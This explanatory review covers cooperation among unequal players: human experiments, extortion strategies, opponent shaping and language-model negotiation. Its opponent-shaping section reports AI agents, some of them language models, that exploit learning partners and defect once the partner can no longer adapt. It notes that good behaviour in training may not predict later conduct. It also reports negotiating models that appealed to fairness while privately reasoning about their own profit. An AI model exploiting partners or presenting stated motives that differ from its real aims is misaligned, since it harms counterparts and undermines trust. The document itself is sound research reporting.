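Players kept contributing even in the misaligned version, but the outcome favored the richer player. A, the poorer player, contributed 63% of a small endowment and earned 43.5 tokens per round, while B contributed 40% of a large one and earned 79.5. Full cooperation would have paid each of them 72.5. When only the endowments were unequal, the richer player earned 78.8 and the poorer 50.6, although full cooperation would have paid both 80. The missing contributions therefore lowered the richer player's earnings by about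 1 token per round and the poorer player's by 29. The poorer player still earned about twice the 25 tokens they would have earned without any cooperation.

In 12.4% of rounds in the misaligned version, both players gave 25 tokens, which was everything A had and a third of what B had, so greed alone doesn't explain B's behaviour. If they did this every round, A would earn 40 and B would earn 90, each 15 more than if neither contributed. This arrangement can last because B needs a δ of only 0.37 to keep to it. If both instead gave the same share of their endowments, their final earnings would be equal, but B would be worse off than with no cooperation at all.

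Hauser and colleagues also simulated players who occasionally compare their strategy with a random alternative and usually switch if the alternative earns more. These players learned to cooperate in the same three versions in which people contributed most. Under unequal endowments and under misaligned inequality, they mostly defected, whereas people still contributed nearly half of what they had. The simulated players sometimes made mistakes, and under permanent retaliation a single mistake would have ended cooperation for good. Cooperation depended instead on a more forgiving strategy called win-stay, lose-shift, in which players give nothing for one round after contributing different shares and then return to full contributions. This short punishment deters only players who have a large stake.

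Hübner, Staab and colleagues (2024) show in *Efficiency and resilience of cooperation in asymmetric social dilemmas* that the best degree of inequality depends on the aim. The most resilient division, which keeps cooperation possible at the lowest δ, is always less unequal than the one that produces the largest total payoff. For A and B above, the most resilient division is 69 to 31 and produces 171 tokens per round. At δ = 0.5, the most productive division that can still sustain full cooperation is 87 to 13, which produces 182. But A's threshold is then exactly 0.5, so any fall in the chance of another round would end full cooperation.

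In simulations, Hübner and colleagues found that groups did best near the more productive division of endowments when conditions favoured cooperation, and near the more resilient one when mistakes were common and cooperation was fragile. In one simulated group of three, the best division gave the least productive player no endowment, although that player still received a third of the proceeds.

Larger groups leave less room for useful inequality. Hübner and colleagues derive a ceiling of (n − 1) / (n − the highest productivity) on the ratio between the largest and smallest endowments in the most resilient division, where n is the number of players. If the highest productivity is 1.9, the ceiling is 10 for two players but only 1.11 for ten, which means the best-endowed of the ten should have at most 11% more than the worst-endowed.

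### When a fixed amount is enough

In Hauser and colleagues' game, every additional token adds to the proceeds. Some joint projects instead succeed or fail as a whole. *The dynamics of cooperation in asymmetric public goods games* (Wang, Hilbe and Zhang, 2026) compared the two cases, with 550 people in the first kind of game and 554 in the second. It used the same five combinations of equal and unequal players, and each pair played about 20 rounds.

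When every token counted, the earlier results held up. Pairs contributed about 70% of their endowments under full equality, unequal productivity and aligned inequality, and about 55% under misaligned inequality. Aligned pairs again earned the largest surplus. Both players contributed their full endowments in 43.5% of rounds under aligned inequality, compared with 18.3% under misaligned inequality.

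In the other game, each player received 20 tokens if the contributions reached a threshold and nothing if they fell short. Here unequal endowments reduced both the success rate and the surplus, even when the more productive player had the larger endowment.

A pair with endowments of 36 and 12, equal productivity and a threshold of 24 can reasonably share the burden in several ways. If each gives 12, the richer player ends with 44 and the poorer with 20. If each gives half of what they have, they end with 38 and 26. Both arrangements are stable even in a single round, because giving less would lose the reward and giving more would waste the extra. The richer player has reason to prefer equal amounts, and the poorer player equal proportions. Wang and colleagues found that pairs with unequal endowments failed most often in the first few rounds, when many of them gave too much or too little in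 total.

Reciprocity does little to help with this problem. Players gave more after their partner had given more in the game where every token counted, but in the threshold game this relationship was weak or even negative, because when one player gives more, the other has less to cover.

In the threshold game, a player with three times the other's endowment and three times the productivity could reach the threshold alone by giving 20 tokens. The strong player gained nothing by doing this, because the reward was also 20 tokens, but the weak player got 20 tokens for free. In a substantial number of pairs, only the strong player contributed. In Colnaghi and colleagues' snowdrift model, by contrast, the weak player did all the work. A strong party that can finish a job alone can therefore end up doing it for both, at least when its effort is so much more effective.

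Wang and colleagues repeated three of the versions with groups of four. Groups with aligned inequality again produced the largest surplus when every token counted, and misaligned groups now contributed about as much as equal ones. In the threshold game, unequal groups did badly in every round, so practice did not make it easier to agree on who should contribute.

### Unequal power to punish

Pairs of cleaner fish, which eat parasites off larger "client" fish, are a standard example of punishment by the strong. If one cleaner bites the client instead of cleaning it, the client leaves and both cleaners lose a meal. The male, which is larger, chases the female when she cheats, and she then behaves better with him. Researchers have not seen females retaliate. Bone, Wallace and colleagues (2015) describe this example in *The Effect of Power Asymmetries on Cooperation and Punishment* and ask whether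 people behave the same way.

An earlier, inconclusive experiment by Nikiforakis, Normann and Wallace (2010) let group members punish each other after a public goods game. Everyone paid the same price to punish, but strong members' punishments did more damage. According to Bone and colleagues, the strong contributed about as much as the weak, punished more and earned more. Unequal power had no effect on the groups' contributions or average earnings. But players did not learn who had punished them, so the weak could not have retaliated.

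Bone and colleagues had 120 people play a prisoner's dilemma that allowed retaliation. They played in pairs for 50 rounds, once with a partner of equal power and once with a partner of unequal power. Mutual cooperation paid each player 1 and mutual defection paid 0. If only one player defected, the defector gained 3 and the cooperator lost 2. After seeing each other's choices, players could pay 1 to punish their partner, which cost the partner 1 if the punisher was weak and 4 if the punisher was strong. Players could also sit out a round, so a weak player could avoid being exploited by a strong one.

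| | Weak, with a weak partner | Weak, with a strong partner | Strong, with a weak partner | Strong, with a strong partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperated | 70% | 77% | 78% | 84% |
| Punished a defector after cooperating | 25% | 31% | 59% | 39% |
| Sat out the round | 12% | 19% | 4% | 8% |
| Retaliated after being punished for defecting | 0% | 21% | 0% | 24% |

Strong players often punished weak defectors, but this did not restore cooperation. Weak players who had defected on a cooperating partner went back to cooperating 35% of the time if the partner punished them and 43% if not, a difference too small to be meaningful. Between two strong players, punishment backfired, with 22% of punished defectors returning to cooperation compared with 71% of those who were not punished. The partner's choice mattered much more than punishment. Defectors switched to cooperation 48% of the time if their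 partner had cooperated and 10% if their partner had also defected.

The fine was large enough to matter. A player who cheated a cooperator earned 3 but then lost 4, ending the round with −1, when cooperating would have earned 1. Bone and colleagues suggest that punishment had little to add. Players could only cooperate or defect, and a partner's cooperation was often enough to get a defector to cooperate again. A punished player could also avoid the next fine by sitting out, and both weak and strong players did this more often after being punished.

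The retaliation is harder to explain. Nobody retaliated against a weak punisher, while about one in five weak players retaliated against a strong one, the opposite of what the fish results would lead us to expect. Bone and colleagues suggest that the targets of strong players may have seen the punishment as an attempt to get ahead instead of a response to cheating. Relative to the partner, a strong player who pays 1 to take 4 gains 3, while a weak player who pays 1 to take 1 gains nothing. However, the researchers did not ask players what they thought, and the experiment produced only 107 opportunities to retaliate.

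Another experiment they discuss, by Nikiforakis, Oechssler and Shah (2014), gives this explanation some support. Senior players could tell junior ones how much to contribute and punish those who disobeyed. The juniors refused when they knew the seniors were exploiting them, and were more likely to obey when they did not fully know what the seniors earned.

In *Power Asymmetries and Punishment in a Prisoner's Dilemma with Variable Cooperative Investment*, Bone, Wallace and colleagues (2016) then tested whether punishment would work if people could respond to it by cooperating a little more. Another 120 participants played 50-round games in which each chose how long to cooperate, from 0 to 5 seconds. Each player earned 1 for every second that both cooperated, and whoever stopped first received a bonus of 6. Both did best by cooperating for the full five seconds, but each was tempted to stop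 just before the other. When a strong player punished, the partner now lost 6, enough to cancel the bonus.

Punishment still had no discernible effect on whether its target cooperated for longer in the next round, and it still provoked retaliation. But some of the odder results disappeared. Weak players now punished strong partners less often than weak partners (14% vs. 19% of the time), and retaliation no longer depended on who was strong. Players also sat out about 3% of rounds, down from 11%, probably because even a player whose partner stopped first could now earn something.

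The threat of punishment may have mattered more than its use. In both experiments, both weak and strong players cooperated more when their partner was strong. In the second, the typical weak player chose 2.5 seconds with a weak partner and 3.3 with a strong one, and the typical strong player chose 3.2 and 3.9. Cooperation in mixed pairs was therefore about halfway between the levels for two weak players and two strong ones. Greater total punishing power in a pair seems to have raised cooperation, and dividing that power unequally did no visible harm. The evidence for this pattern is weaker in the second experiment than in the first. A strong partner's cooperation could also have encouraged people as much as the fear of a fine did.

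The stakes were also tiny. A strong player's punishment cost its target 24 pence in the first experiment and 12 pence in the second, and punishment could not escalate. Bone and colleagues note that a female cleaner fish could be killed if she provokes a larger male. Weak players who retaliate over a few pence might not retaliate against someone who could ruin them.

### The right to move last

Someone who moves last can see what the others have left and take it. Cox, Ostrom and Walker (2011), in *Bosses and Kings*, studied this kind of power in single-round games. Everyone moved at the same time in the baseline, while in the main treatments a powerful player, the boss or the king, moved after the others. The researchers ran matching versions of a public goods game and a common-pool game to compare how power affects giving to a fund and taking from a shared stock.

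In Borah's later version of the game, which has a 120-dollar pool, the payoffs depend on how much the last player is allowed to take. Suppose the first three players take 15 dollars each and leave 75. A selfish boss, who may take at most 30, ends with a payoff of 21.25 and leaves the others with 16.25 each. A selfish king takes all 75, ends with a payoff of 25 and leaves the others with 5 each. If the king had also taken only 15, all four would have received 20.

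A king also gives the others more reason to take from the pool. Under a boss, each additional dollar that a first mover takes adds only a twelfth of a dollar to that player's payoff, because a quarter of whatever stays in the pool comes back to them. Under a king who will empty the pool, nothing comes back, so the same dollar adds a third of a dollar, four times as much.

Cox and colleagues' game has only one round, so the first movers cannot punish a greedy king later. Any restraint the king shows must come from something other than fear of retaliation, such as a sense of fairness. The design therefore tests how powerful people treat those who cannot retaliate, and whether others trust the powerful to be fair. It cannot show whether repeated play would make a king less greedy.

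### Which inequalities did damage

Cooperation suffered most when inequality left one player with little to gain from cooperating. In Bland and colleagues' experiment, when one player had a smaller reward, both players cooperated only as much as pairs in which both had the small reward. In Hauser and colleagues' experiment, giving one of two equally productive players three quarters of the endowment had a similar effect, and giving that share to the less productive player was slightly worse for cooperation. In Wang and colleagues' threshold games, both players had something to gain, but cooperation suffered because they disagreed about how to share the cost. Unequal endowments gave them more than one fair way to divide it.

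Unequal productivity did not harm cooperation by itself when every contribution counted, and giving more productive players larger endowments increased total gains. Unequal power to punish also left cooperation largely intact. These results are encouraging for weaker players, but in those experiments the strong player still earned more from mutual cooperation than from mutual defection, and the weak player could always stop cooperating or sit out.

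The gaps were also modest, with endowments at three to one and fines at no more than six to one. The claim that extreme inequality makes cooperation impossible comes from Hauser and colleagues' mathematics and simulations, since none of their participants held more than three quarters of the tokens. When people faced a dilemma in which full cooperation could not last, they kept cooperating but settled on smaller contributions, and the poorer player bore most of the loss.

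## Can the stronger side keep cooperation going and take most of the gain?

In the experiments with unequal endowments, the richer player finished well ahead but held back contributions, so total earnings fell. A strong player would do even better by cooperating only some of the time with a partner who always cooperates. The folk theorem shows that such an arrangement can last, but it doesn't show how one player could bring it about.

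### A strategy that fixes the division

In 2012, the physicists William Press and Freeman Dyson proved that a player in the repeated prisoner's dilemma who remembers only the previous round can force a linear relation between the two players' average payoffs, as *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* explains. The partner can change both payoffs but not the relation between them. Game theorists call strategies that do this zero-determinant strategies, after a step in the proof.

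Extortion strategies are one kind. A player's surplus is what it earns above the payoff for mutual defection, P. According to *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (2012), an extortioner guarantees that its own surplus exceeds the partner's by a fixed percentage:

own average − P = χ × (partner's average − P)

The extortion factor χ is greater than 1. With the usual payoffs and χ = 3, the extortioner gains three points above 1 for every point the partner gains. One strategy that enforces this is:

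| Last round | Own payoff − 1 | Partner's payoff − 1 | Own − 3 × partner's | Chance of cooperating next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 2 | 2 | −4 | 11/13 |
| Only the extortioner cooperated | −1 | 4 | −13 | 1/2 |
| Only the partner cooperated | 4 | −1 | 7 | 7/26 |
| Both defected | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each entry in the last column is 1 if the extortioner has just cooperated, or 0 if it has just defected, plus the previous column's entry divided by 26. After mutual cooperation, for example, the chance is 1 − 4/26 = 11/13. The amount added or subtracted is the expected change in how often the extortioner cooperates. That frequency cannot rise or fall forever, so the changes average out to zero over a long game. The previous column must then average zero too, which means that the extortioner's average surplus is three times the partner's.

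The partner's choice of strategy determines how much there is to divide:

| Partner's strategy | Extortioner's average | Partner's average |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 3.73 | 1.91 |
| Cooperates half the time, at random | 2.56 | 1.52 |
| Always defects | 1 | 1 |
| Tit-for-tat | 1 | 1 |
| The same extortion strategy | 1 | 1 |

The partner can raise its own payoff only by raising the extortioner's three times as much, and it does best by always cooperating. The extortioner then cooperates in 7 rounds out of 11. The joint payoff is 5.64, compared with 6 under full cooperation, so extortion mostly changes how the total is divided and reduces it only a little. A larger χ makes the division more unequal. At χ = 10, a partner that always cooperates earns 1.31 and the extortioner earns 4.13. As χ grows, the partner's payoff approaches 1 and the extortioner's approaches 4.33, which is the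 most unequal division that the folk theorem allows in this game.

### Why equals resist

A partner can resist extortion with a fairly small loss. If it cooperates half the time instead of always, it loses 0.39 per round and the extortioner loses 1.16. Tit-for-tat resists completely. Over a long game it earns the same as its opponent, and under the relation the extortioner enforces, equal payoffs mean that both earn 1. The extortioner would earn 3 if it gave up extortion and cooperated. Which player gives way therefore depends on which one can hold out longer or convince the other that it will never change.

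Extortion also loses its advantage as it spreads through a single population, because extortioners meet each other more often. When two meet, each demands three times the other's surplus, which is possible only if both surpluses are zero. Extortioners avoid this problem if they all belong to one group and interact only with members of another. *The Evolution of Extortion* gives the example of a host species and its endosymbionts, the organisms that live inside it, and suggests that extortion strategies could let the host enslave them.

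People resist extortion. *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma* (Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski, 2014) matched participants with either an extortionate or a generous opponent. The extortioners earned more than each person they played, but less than the generous opponents. People refused to cooperate fully with the extortioners, which reduced their own earnings but reduced the extortioners' earnings more. *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain* reports similar costly resistance, and found that extortion paid only when the experimenters added an outside bonus.

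People resist less when resisting cannot change how the other side plays. In *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, participants played long games and knew that they were playing a computer. The programs were fixed, so refusing to cooperate could not change their behaviour as it might change a person's. Once participants had learned how their program played, they cooperated about as much with an extortionate program as with a generous one, and the extortionate programs earned more. More than half of the extortionate programs averaged more than they would have earned from mutual cooperation.

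*Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff* (D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo, 2021) found that people tried to extort each other, but succeeded only in games where extortion was part of a Nash equilibrium. In the other games, cooperation broke down. Extortion is not an equilibrium in the example above, because the extortioner could earn 5 by always defecting against a partner who always cooperates. Extortion works only if the partner would stop cooperating when the extortioner became greedier, or if the extortioner is committed to its strategy.

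### When the strong can replace the weak

A weak player loses more by resisting when the strong player has another partner available. Hilbe, Hagel and Milinski (2016) tested this with 167 biology students in *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*. In each group, one strong player played a separate prisoner's dilemma with each of two weak players for 60 rounds, and nobody knew when the game would end. The game used the usual payoffs at 10 cents per point, so each player earned 30 cents for mutual cooperation and 10 cents for mutual defection.

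In 29 of the 46 groups, a third weak player sat out and earned nothing. After every ten rounds, the strong player could swap one of the two active partners for the inactive one. The other 17 groups had no third weak player and no replacement. The table gives average earnings in cents per game:

| Groups | Strong cooperated | Weak cooperated | Strong earned | Weak earned | Joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
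| No replacement (17) | 38.6% | 42.4% | 20.7 | 18.8 | 39.5 |
| Replacement (29) | 45.3% | 55.2% | 24.3 | 19.4 | 43.7 |
| – strong player extorted (13) | 37.1% | 59.2% | 27.1 | 16.1 | 43.2 |
| – strong player did not (16) | 51.9% | 51.9% | 22.1 | 22.1 | 44.2 |

Groups with replacement cooperated more and earned more in total, but nearly all of the increase went to the strong players. Weak players earned about the same per game with or without replacement. But because three of them competed for two places, the average weak player took home about €7.80, compared with €11.30 without replacement.

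The evidence that replacement raised cooperation is weaker than the evidence that it changed how the gain was divided. With replacement, weak players cooperated 43.5% of the time in the first 20 rounds and 64.4% in the last 20. Without it, their cooperation rose from 35.0% to 49.6%, but this condition had fewer groups and the increase was not statistically significant.

Strong players punished low cooperation by replacing weak players. They replaced 51% of the weak players who had cooperated in half of the rounds or fewer, and 17% of those who had cooperated more often. A weak player who cooperated less than the other active weak player had a 61% chance of being replaced, so weak players had to compete with each other as well as satisfy the strong player. The few who resisted extortion were usually replaced soon. In questionnaires after the game, many replaced players seemed to regret how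 they had played early on.

Hilbe and colleagues counted a strong player as an extortioner if that player cooperated at least 10% less than the weak players and the more cooperative weak player earned more than the less cooperative one. Of the 29 strong players who could replace partners, 13 were extortioners, compared with only 1 of the 17 who could not. The extortioners responded to defection much as tit-for-tat does, but cooperated after only 43% of their partners' cooperative moves. On average, they earned 17.1 cents more than mutual defection would have paid, while their partners earned 6.1 cents more. The ratio of 2.8 is close to the factor of 3 in the example.

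Extortion barely reduced the joint payoff. The two players together earned 43.2 cents per game in groups with an extortioner and 44.2 cents in the other groups with replacement. Extortioners gained 5 cents over other strong players, but this may overstate the benefit of extortion because the researchers identified extortioners from how the game went. Some strong players may have turned to extortion because their partners were unusually compliant.

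Replacement also lowers a weak player's reservation value from 10 cents per game to zero, because the strong player can leave that player without a game. Hilbe and colleagues show that equilibria exist in which the strong player defects in almost every round while both partners always cooperate. No group came close to this. The highest-earning strong player averaged 34.3 cents per game out of a possible 50, and 16 of the 29 strong players did not extort at all. The extortioners averaged 27.1 cents, less than the 30 they would have earned from steady mutual cooperation.

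### Shaping how the other side learns

A learned agent could gain a similar advantage through opponent shaping, by steering an ordinary learner that ignores how its partner learns. In recent methods, a shaper's training proceeds as follows:

1. The two agents play an episode, such as 20 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma.
2. The ordinary learner updates its policy to raise its own payoff, given how the shaper has just played.
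3. They play another episode and the learner updates again. Several episodes make up a trial.
4. Only when the trial ends does the shaper update its own policy, to raise its total payoff over all the episodes.

Suppose the shaper loses some points in the first two episodes by rewarding cooperation. If the learner then cooperates more in the later episodes, the shaper's gains count towards the same total as its early losses, so it can learn that rewarding cooperation early raised that total. An agent that updated after every episode would take only the loss into account.

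*Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) introduced this approach as M-FOS. Earlier methods needed to know the opponent's learning rule to calculate how its next update would respond to the shaper's play, and they looked only a few steps ahead. M-FOS learns from the results alone, over trials of 100 episodes. *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (Khan, Willi and colleagues, 2024) simplified the method into a single network called Shaper, which keeps its memory from one episode to the next. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) adapted it to language models. Both agents ran on a small Google model, Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters, and chose each move by producing a single letter.

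The table gives average payoffs per round in the prisoner's dilemma. The studies used different payoffs, so the second column gives the reference points:

| Study | Both defect / both cooperate | Two ordinary learners | Shaper | Its opponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | −2 / −1 | −1.98 | −0.51 | −2.14 |
| Khan and colleagues | −2 / −1 | −2.0 | −0.1 | −2.8 |
| Garcia Segura and colleagues | 1 / 3 | 1.00 | 3.96 | 0.10 |

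In every case, the shaper earned more than it would have under mutual cooperation, and its opponent earned less than it would have under mutual defection. The joint payoff still rose each time. Between the language models, it doubled from 2.00 to 4.06, even though the exploited model earned 90% less than it would have against another ordinary learner.

A partner that plays its best reply to an extortionate policy earns at least the mutual-defection payoff. Shaping can push a learner below that payoff, because learners take time to find their best reply. The M-FOS shaper played tit-for-tat until the learner became cooperative. It then alternated between an extortionate policy and defection, so the learner kept adjusting to a policy the shaper had already abandoned.

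To test this explanation, Lu and colleagues showed the opponent the shaper's next policy and let it calculate a nearly perfect reply. The shaper's average score fell from −0.51 to −0.71, and its policy came close to an extortion strategy. A faster-learning opponent therefore reduced the exploitation but did not end it.

The language-model shaper also started cooperative. It then cut its cooperation sharply, held it for a while at a level that kept the learner cooperating, and finally reduced it to almost nothing. By the end, the learner was cooperating with an agent that nearly always defected, although the learner could have earned at least 1 per round by defecting. One likely reason is that a learner that has almost stopped defecting rarely finds out that defecting would earn it more. In a related experiment where both models began by choosing the same move almost every time, Garcia Segura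 and colleagues had to add a reward for variety before some of the models tried any other move.

The shaper's advantage came from seeing how its opponent changed from one episode to the next. Extra information alone did not explain it, because when Garcia Segura and colleagues gave one of two ordinary learners a running count of past outcomes within each episode, both still ended up defecting. The shaper also did well against opponents that started out less cooperative, though these took longer to exploit. Describing the payoffs in a table reduced the shaper's average to 3.50 and raised its opponent's to 0.53.

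Shapers hold back only while the other side can still respond. Khan and colleagues tested this by stopping the opponent's learning after two episodes. Shaper detected the change and defected from then on, whether or not the opponent's final policy was cooperative. So a strong agent's good behaviour during training may reveal little about how it would treat a partner that can no longer adapt.

### Shaping that helps both sides

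Shaping does not always hurt the weaker learner. Khan and colleagues also used a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which agents move around a grid, collect "cooperate" and "defect" coins, and then interact using what they collected. Two ordinary learners playing each other earned 5.6 each per episode. When Shaper played an ordinary learner, Shaper earned 22.4 and the learner earned 21.5. When M-FOS was the shaper, it earned 15.5 and the ordinary learner earned 23.9.

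Shaper did this by collecting most of the coins early in the trial, especially the "defect" coins. The learner had mostly "cooperate" coins left to collect, received some reward for using them, and became more cooperative. But in another grid game, where agents gain by taking each other's coins, Shaper averaged 4.6 and its opponent −3.4. The same method can help or exploit the weaker learner, depending on the game.

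The outcome also depends on the shaper's payoffs. Garcia Segura and colleagues changed the prisoner's dilemma so that the shaper received 6 for mutual cooperation, and left every other payoff the same. The shaper then led its opponent to steady cooperation, and the opponent received 2.86 per round instead of 0.10. The opponent was no better protected than before, but the shaper no longer gained more by exploiting it than by cooperating.

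### When two shapers meet

Exploitation may end if both sides can shape each other's learning. Two M-FOS agents trained together mostly played tit-for-tat and earned −1.01 each, almost exactly the payoff for full cooperation. But Lu and colleagues first trained them against ordinary learners and only gradually replaced these with other shapers, because agents that simply train together tend to be unstable and to depend heavily on their starting policies.

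Weis and colleagues show how two extortioners can come to cooperate. They first trained an agent in 100-round games against opponents with randomly chosen fixed strategies. It learned to infer from the moves what kind of opponent it faced and to adapt within the game. They then froze this agent's network, so that it could still adapt during a game but no longer learn from one game to the next, and trained a second agent against it. The second agent learned to extort the first. When they trained two such extortioners against each other, both became more cooperative, within each game and over the course of training.

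The earlier result that two extortioners earn only the mutual-defection payoff doesn't apply here, because it assumes that neither ever changes its strategy. Both agents in this experiment could learn, and the best reply to extortion is to cooperate more. Each therefore moved the other towards cooperation, and neither could keep the larger share.

This happened only when the agents could adapt during a game. Weis and colleagues trained another set of agents that played half their games against other learners and half against fixed strategies. These agents learned to cooperate. When the researchers removed the fixed strategies, or told the agents in advance whom they were facing, the agents ended up in mutual defection.

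Shapers do not always cooperate with each other. Khan and colleagues trained different kinds of shaper against ordinary learners, then paired them with each other in the grid game without further training. Two copies of Shaper earned 16.5 each and two copies of M-FOS earned 16.3 each, but when Shaper and M-FOS met, they earned only 7.3 and 5.1. Two copies of a third, simpler shaper earned nothing. Equal skill at shaping is therefore not enough for cooperation, and agents may also need to have trained against opponents like the ones they meet.

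Garcia Segura and colleagues' experiments with language models always paired one shaper with one ordinary learner, so they offer no comparable result. Their results also concern a model that a developer retrains after every 20 rounds with the same opponent. Language models in use more often resemble Weis and colleagues' frozen agent, because their weights stay fixed. That agent could also be extorted, but it was a small network trained for one game.

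### Bargaining between unequal models

When language models bargain over prices, the stronger model can take more without special training. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) had models act as a seller and a buyer negotiating a quantity and a total payment. Each unit costs the seller $30, and the buyer can resell it for $60. Demand averages either 80 or 40 units, and only the buyer knows which. The two alternate offers for up to ten rounds, and both get nothing if they fail to agree.

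In 480 of these negotiations, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 faced the smaller GPT-5-mini. GPT-5.2 earned an average of $931 when it sold to GPT-5-mini, while GPT-5-mini earned $680 when it sold to GPT-5.2. The table gives the buyer's share of the gain for each pairing:

| | GPT-5.2 buys | GPT-5-mini buys |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.2 sells** | 37.9% | 35.2% |
| **GPT-5-mini sells** | 52.3% | 41.9% |

GPT-5.2 took a larger share than GPT-5-mini did against the same opponent, whether it was buying or selling. It did so partly by holding out longer. Negotiations lasted 2.46 rounds on average when GPT-5.2 sold to the weaker model and 2.03 when the weaker model was the seller.

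The difference in capability hardly affected the joint gain. The unequal pairs always reached agreement and captured 96.8% of the largest possible gain, compared with 96.1% for pairs of identical models. The 96.8% figure combines both role assignments, but even if pairs in one assignment had captured the whole gain, pairs in the other would still have captured about 94%. The $251 difference in the seller's profit therefore comes mostly from how the pairs divided the gain. These figures don't account for delay. If each round of waiting reduced the value of a deal by 10%, the extra time GPT-5.2 took as a seller would reduce the gain by about 4%.

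Liang and Xu compare this with Anthropic's *Project Deal*, in which employees' Claude agents traded real belongings and the more capable agents sold for more and bought for less. But the advantage did not hold reliably between models from different companies. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max was among the most capable models in the study, yet as a seller it kept only 27% of the gain against GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Gemini kept 48% as a seller and 67% as a buyer. How companies train their models may matter as much as capability, though the experiment cannot show which part of training is responsible.

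When each model negotiated with a copy of itself, the three least capable models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19% of negotiations, although their instructions told them to reject such contracts. The three most capable models never accepted one. GPT-4o-mini made many of the errors, usually because the buyer overestimated what it could earn from reselling. In theory, a weak party can always refuse terms worse than its outside option, but this protects it only if it can recognise them.

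### Bargaining strength that models leave unused

In Liang and Xu's negotiations, the stronger side got less of the gain than bargaining theory predicts. Liang and Xu told both agents how much each side discounted the next round. In theory, the more patient side gets more, because the other would rather accept a poor offer now than a better one later. When the seller was more patient, with a discount factor of 0.9 against the buyer's 0.4, the buyer's predicted share was about 13%, but buyers got 40%. With the discount factors reversed, the buyer's predicted share was about 91%, and buyers got 71%.

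All nine models agreed to more equal shares than theory predicts. Models from different companies did the same when they negotiated with each other. The patient side still got more, so the models responded to a strong position, but they used only part of that advantage.

A sense of fairness or weak strategic reasoning could explain an even division. Liang and Xu found that models sometimes appealed to fairness in their messages while their private reasoning concerned their own profit, so an even division is not good evidence that a model prefers one. Their experiment also provides little evidence about power that comes from having other partners, because both sides' outside options were always worth zero.

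Patience affected the split more than capability did. In negotiations between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini, the buyer's share ranged from about 26% when the seller was the patient side to 67% when the buyer was, a difference of about 40 percentage points. Swapping which model bought and which sold changed the buyer's share by 17 points. A discount factor in the agent's instructions sets its patience, and the company deploying the agent can choose a value that differs from its real cost of waiting. A company with the weaker model might therefore recover some of the gain by instructing its agent to be more patient.

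## Do reinforcement learners cooperate when rewards and abilities are unequal?

A shaper is stronger than its partner because it accounts for how the partner learns. Learners can also be unequal in simpler ways, such as when one earns more for the same work or its actions have larger effects. Demir and colleagues trained ordinary learners, which did not account for how the others learned, in simulated worlds with inequalities like these.

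### Coins and Harvest

In Coins, a red agent and a blue agent move around a grid where coins of both colours appear one at a time. An agent earns 1 for each coin it collects, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2. An agent therefore cooperates by collecting only its own colour. Harvest resembles the apple field described earlier, with ten agents that each earn 1 per apple and can fire a beam that puts another agent in time-out for 25 steps. Agents cooperate by letting sparse patches regrow and not firing at agents that do the same.

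Demir and colleagues made two unequal versions of each world:

| World | What differs |
|---|---|
| Coins, unequal rewards | One agent earns 1.5 per coin and loses 3 when the other takes its coin; the other earns 0.5 and loses 1 |
| Coins, biased spawning | When one of the agents takes the other's coin, only coins of its own colour appear for the next 25 steps |
| Harvest, unequal rewards | Five agents earn 1.5 per apple and five earn 0.5 |
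| Harvest, unequal beams | Five agents have a wider beam |

All four remained social dilemmas. When the researchers forced some agents to cooperate, the agents that were free to defect earned more.

The learners were independent Q-learners with some memory of earlier steps, so they could in principle have learned to reciprocate. None of the groups learned to cooperate. In Coins with unequal rewards, both agents took every coin they could, and their average return fell to zero because their losses cancelled their gains. Suppose two coins of each colour appear and each agent takes one of each. The high-reward agent gains 3 from the coins it takes and loses 3 because the other agent took one of its colour, while the low-reward agent gains 1 and loses 1. If both had cooperated by taking only their own colour, they would have earned 3 and 1.

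In Harvest, the agents fired at each other and stripped the field. Agents with wide beams did more of the damage when beam widths were unequal, and low-reward agents were more aggressive when rewards were unequal. In the coin game, biased spawning harmed the agent whose colour it favoured. After that agent took the other's coin, the next coins to appear were all its own colour, and the other agent took many of them.

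### Is inequality to blame?

Equal learners might have failed too, so these failures do not show that inequality harms cooperation. In the two versions with unequal rewards, each agent's payoffs are those of the equal game multiplied by 1.5 or 0.5. Each agent therefore has exactly as much reason to defect as in the equal game, as was also true in the Bonn experiment. Inequality still reduced cooperation in Bonn, but people can compare their earnings with their partner's, while a plain Q-learner responds only to its own reward.

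Demir and colleagues also ran the equal versions, mainly to tune the two fairness methods described below. In the equal version of Harvest, plain learners did worse than learners with either method.

Other experiments show more directly that equal learners fail to cooperate. In *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation*, Morri, Abusitta and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of identical agents with PPO, a widely used method that adjusts the probability of each action directly. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the agents ended up defecting on each other and earned 2 per round as a pair, when full cooperation would have paid 6. They also earned 4 out of a possible 8 in a stag hunt, a game in which an agent whose partner cooperates earns more by cooperating than by defecting.

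This failure can be proved for some learners. In *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection*, Russell, Leung and Turrini (2026) study a population of equal learners, each of which cooperates with a probability that it adjusts only between episodes. They prove that, on average, the population moves to pure defection if agents always keep the same partner or always switch. These agents cannot respond to a partner's last move, so keeping the same partner gives neither side a reason to cooperate. The proof does not cover Demir and colleagues' agents, which had memory but also defected.

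We can therefore learn little about the effect of inequality from the plain learners, because they did not cooperate even when they were equal. A better test needs agents that cooperate under equal conditions.

### Rewards for fairness

Designers can produce such agents by adding a fairness term to the reward. Demir and colleagues tested two versions. Both start from an agent's recent earnings, which they update at every step:

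recent earnings = 0.99 × 0.9 × previous recent earnings + reward

The first version, inequity aversion, subtracts a penalty for earning less than others and another for earning more:

adjusted reward = reward − envy weight × (total by which others are ahead) / (N − 1) − guilt weight × (total by which the agent is ahead of others) / (N − 1)

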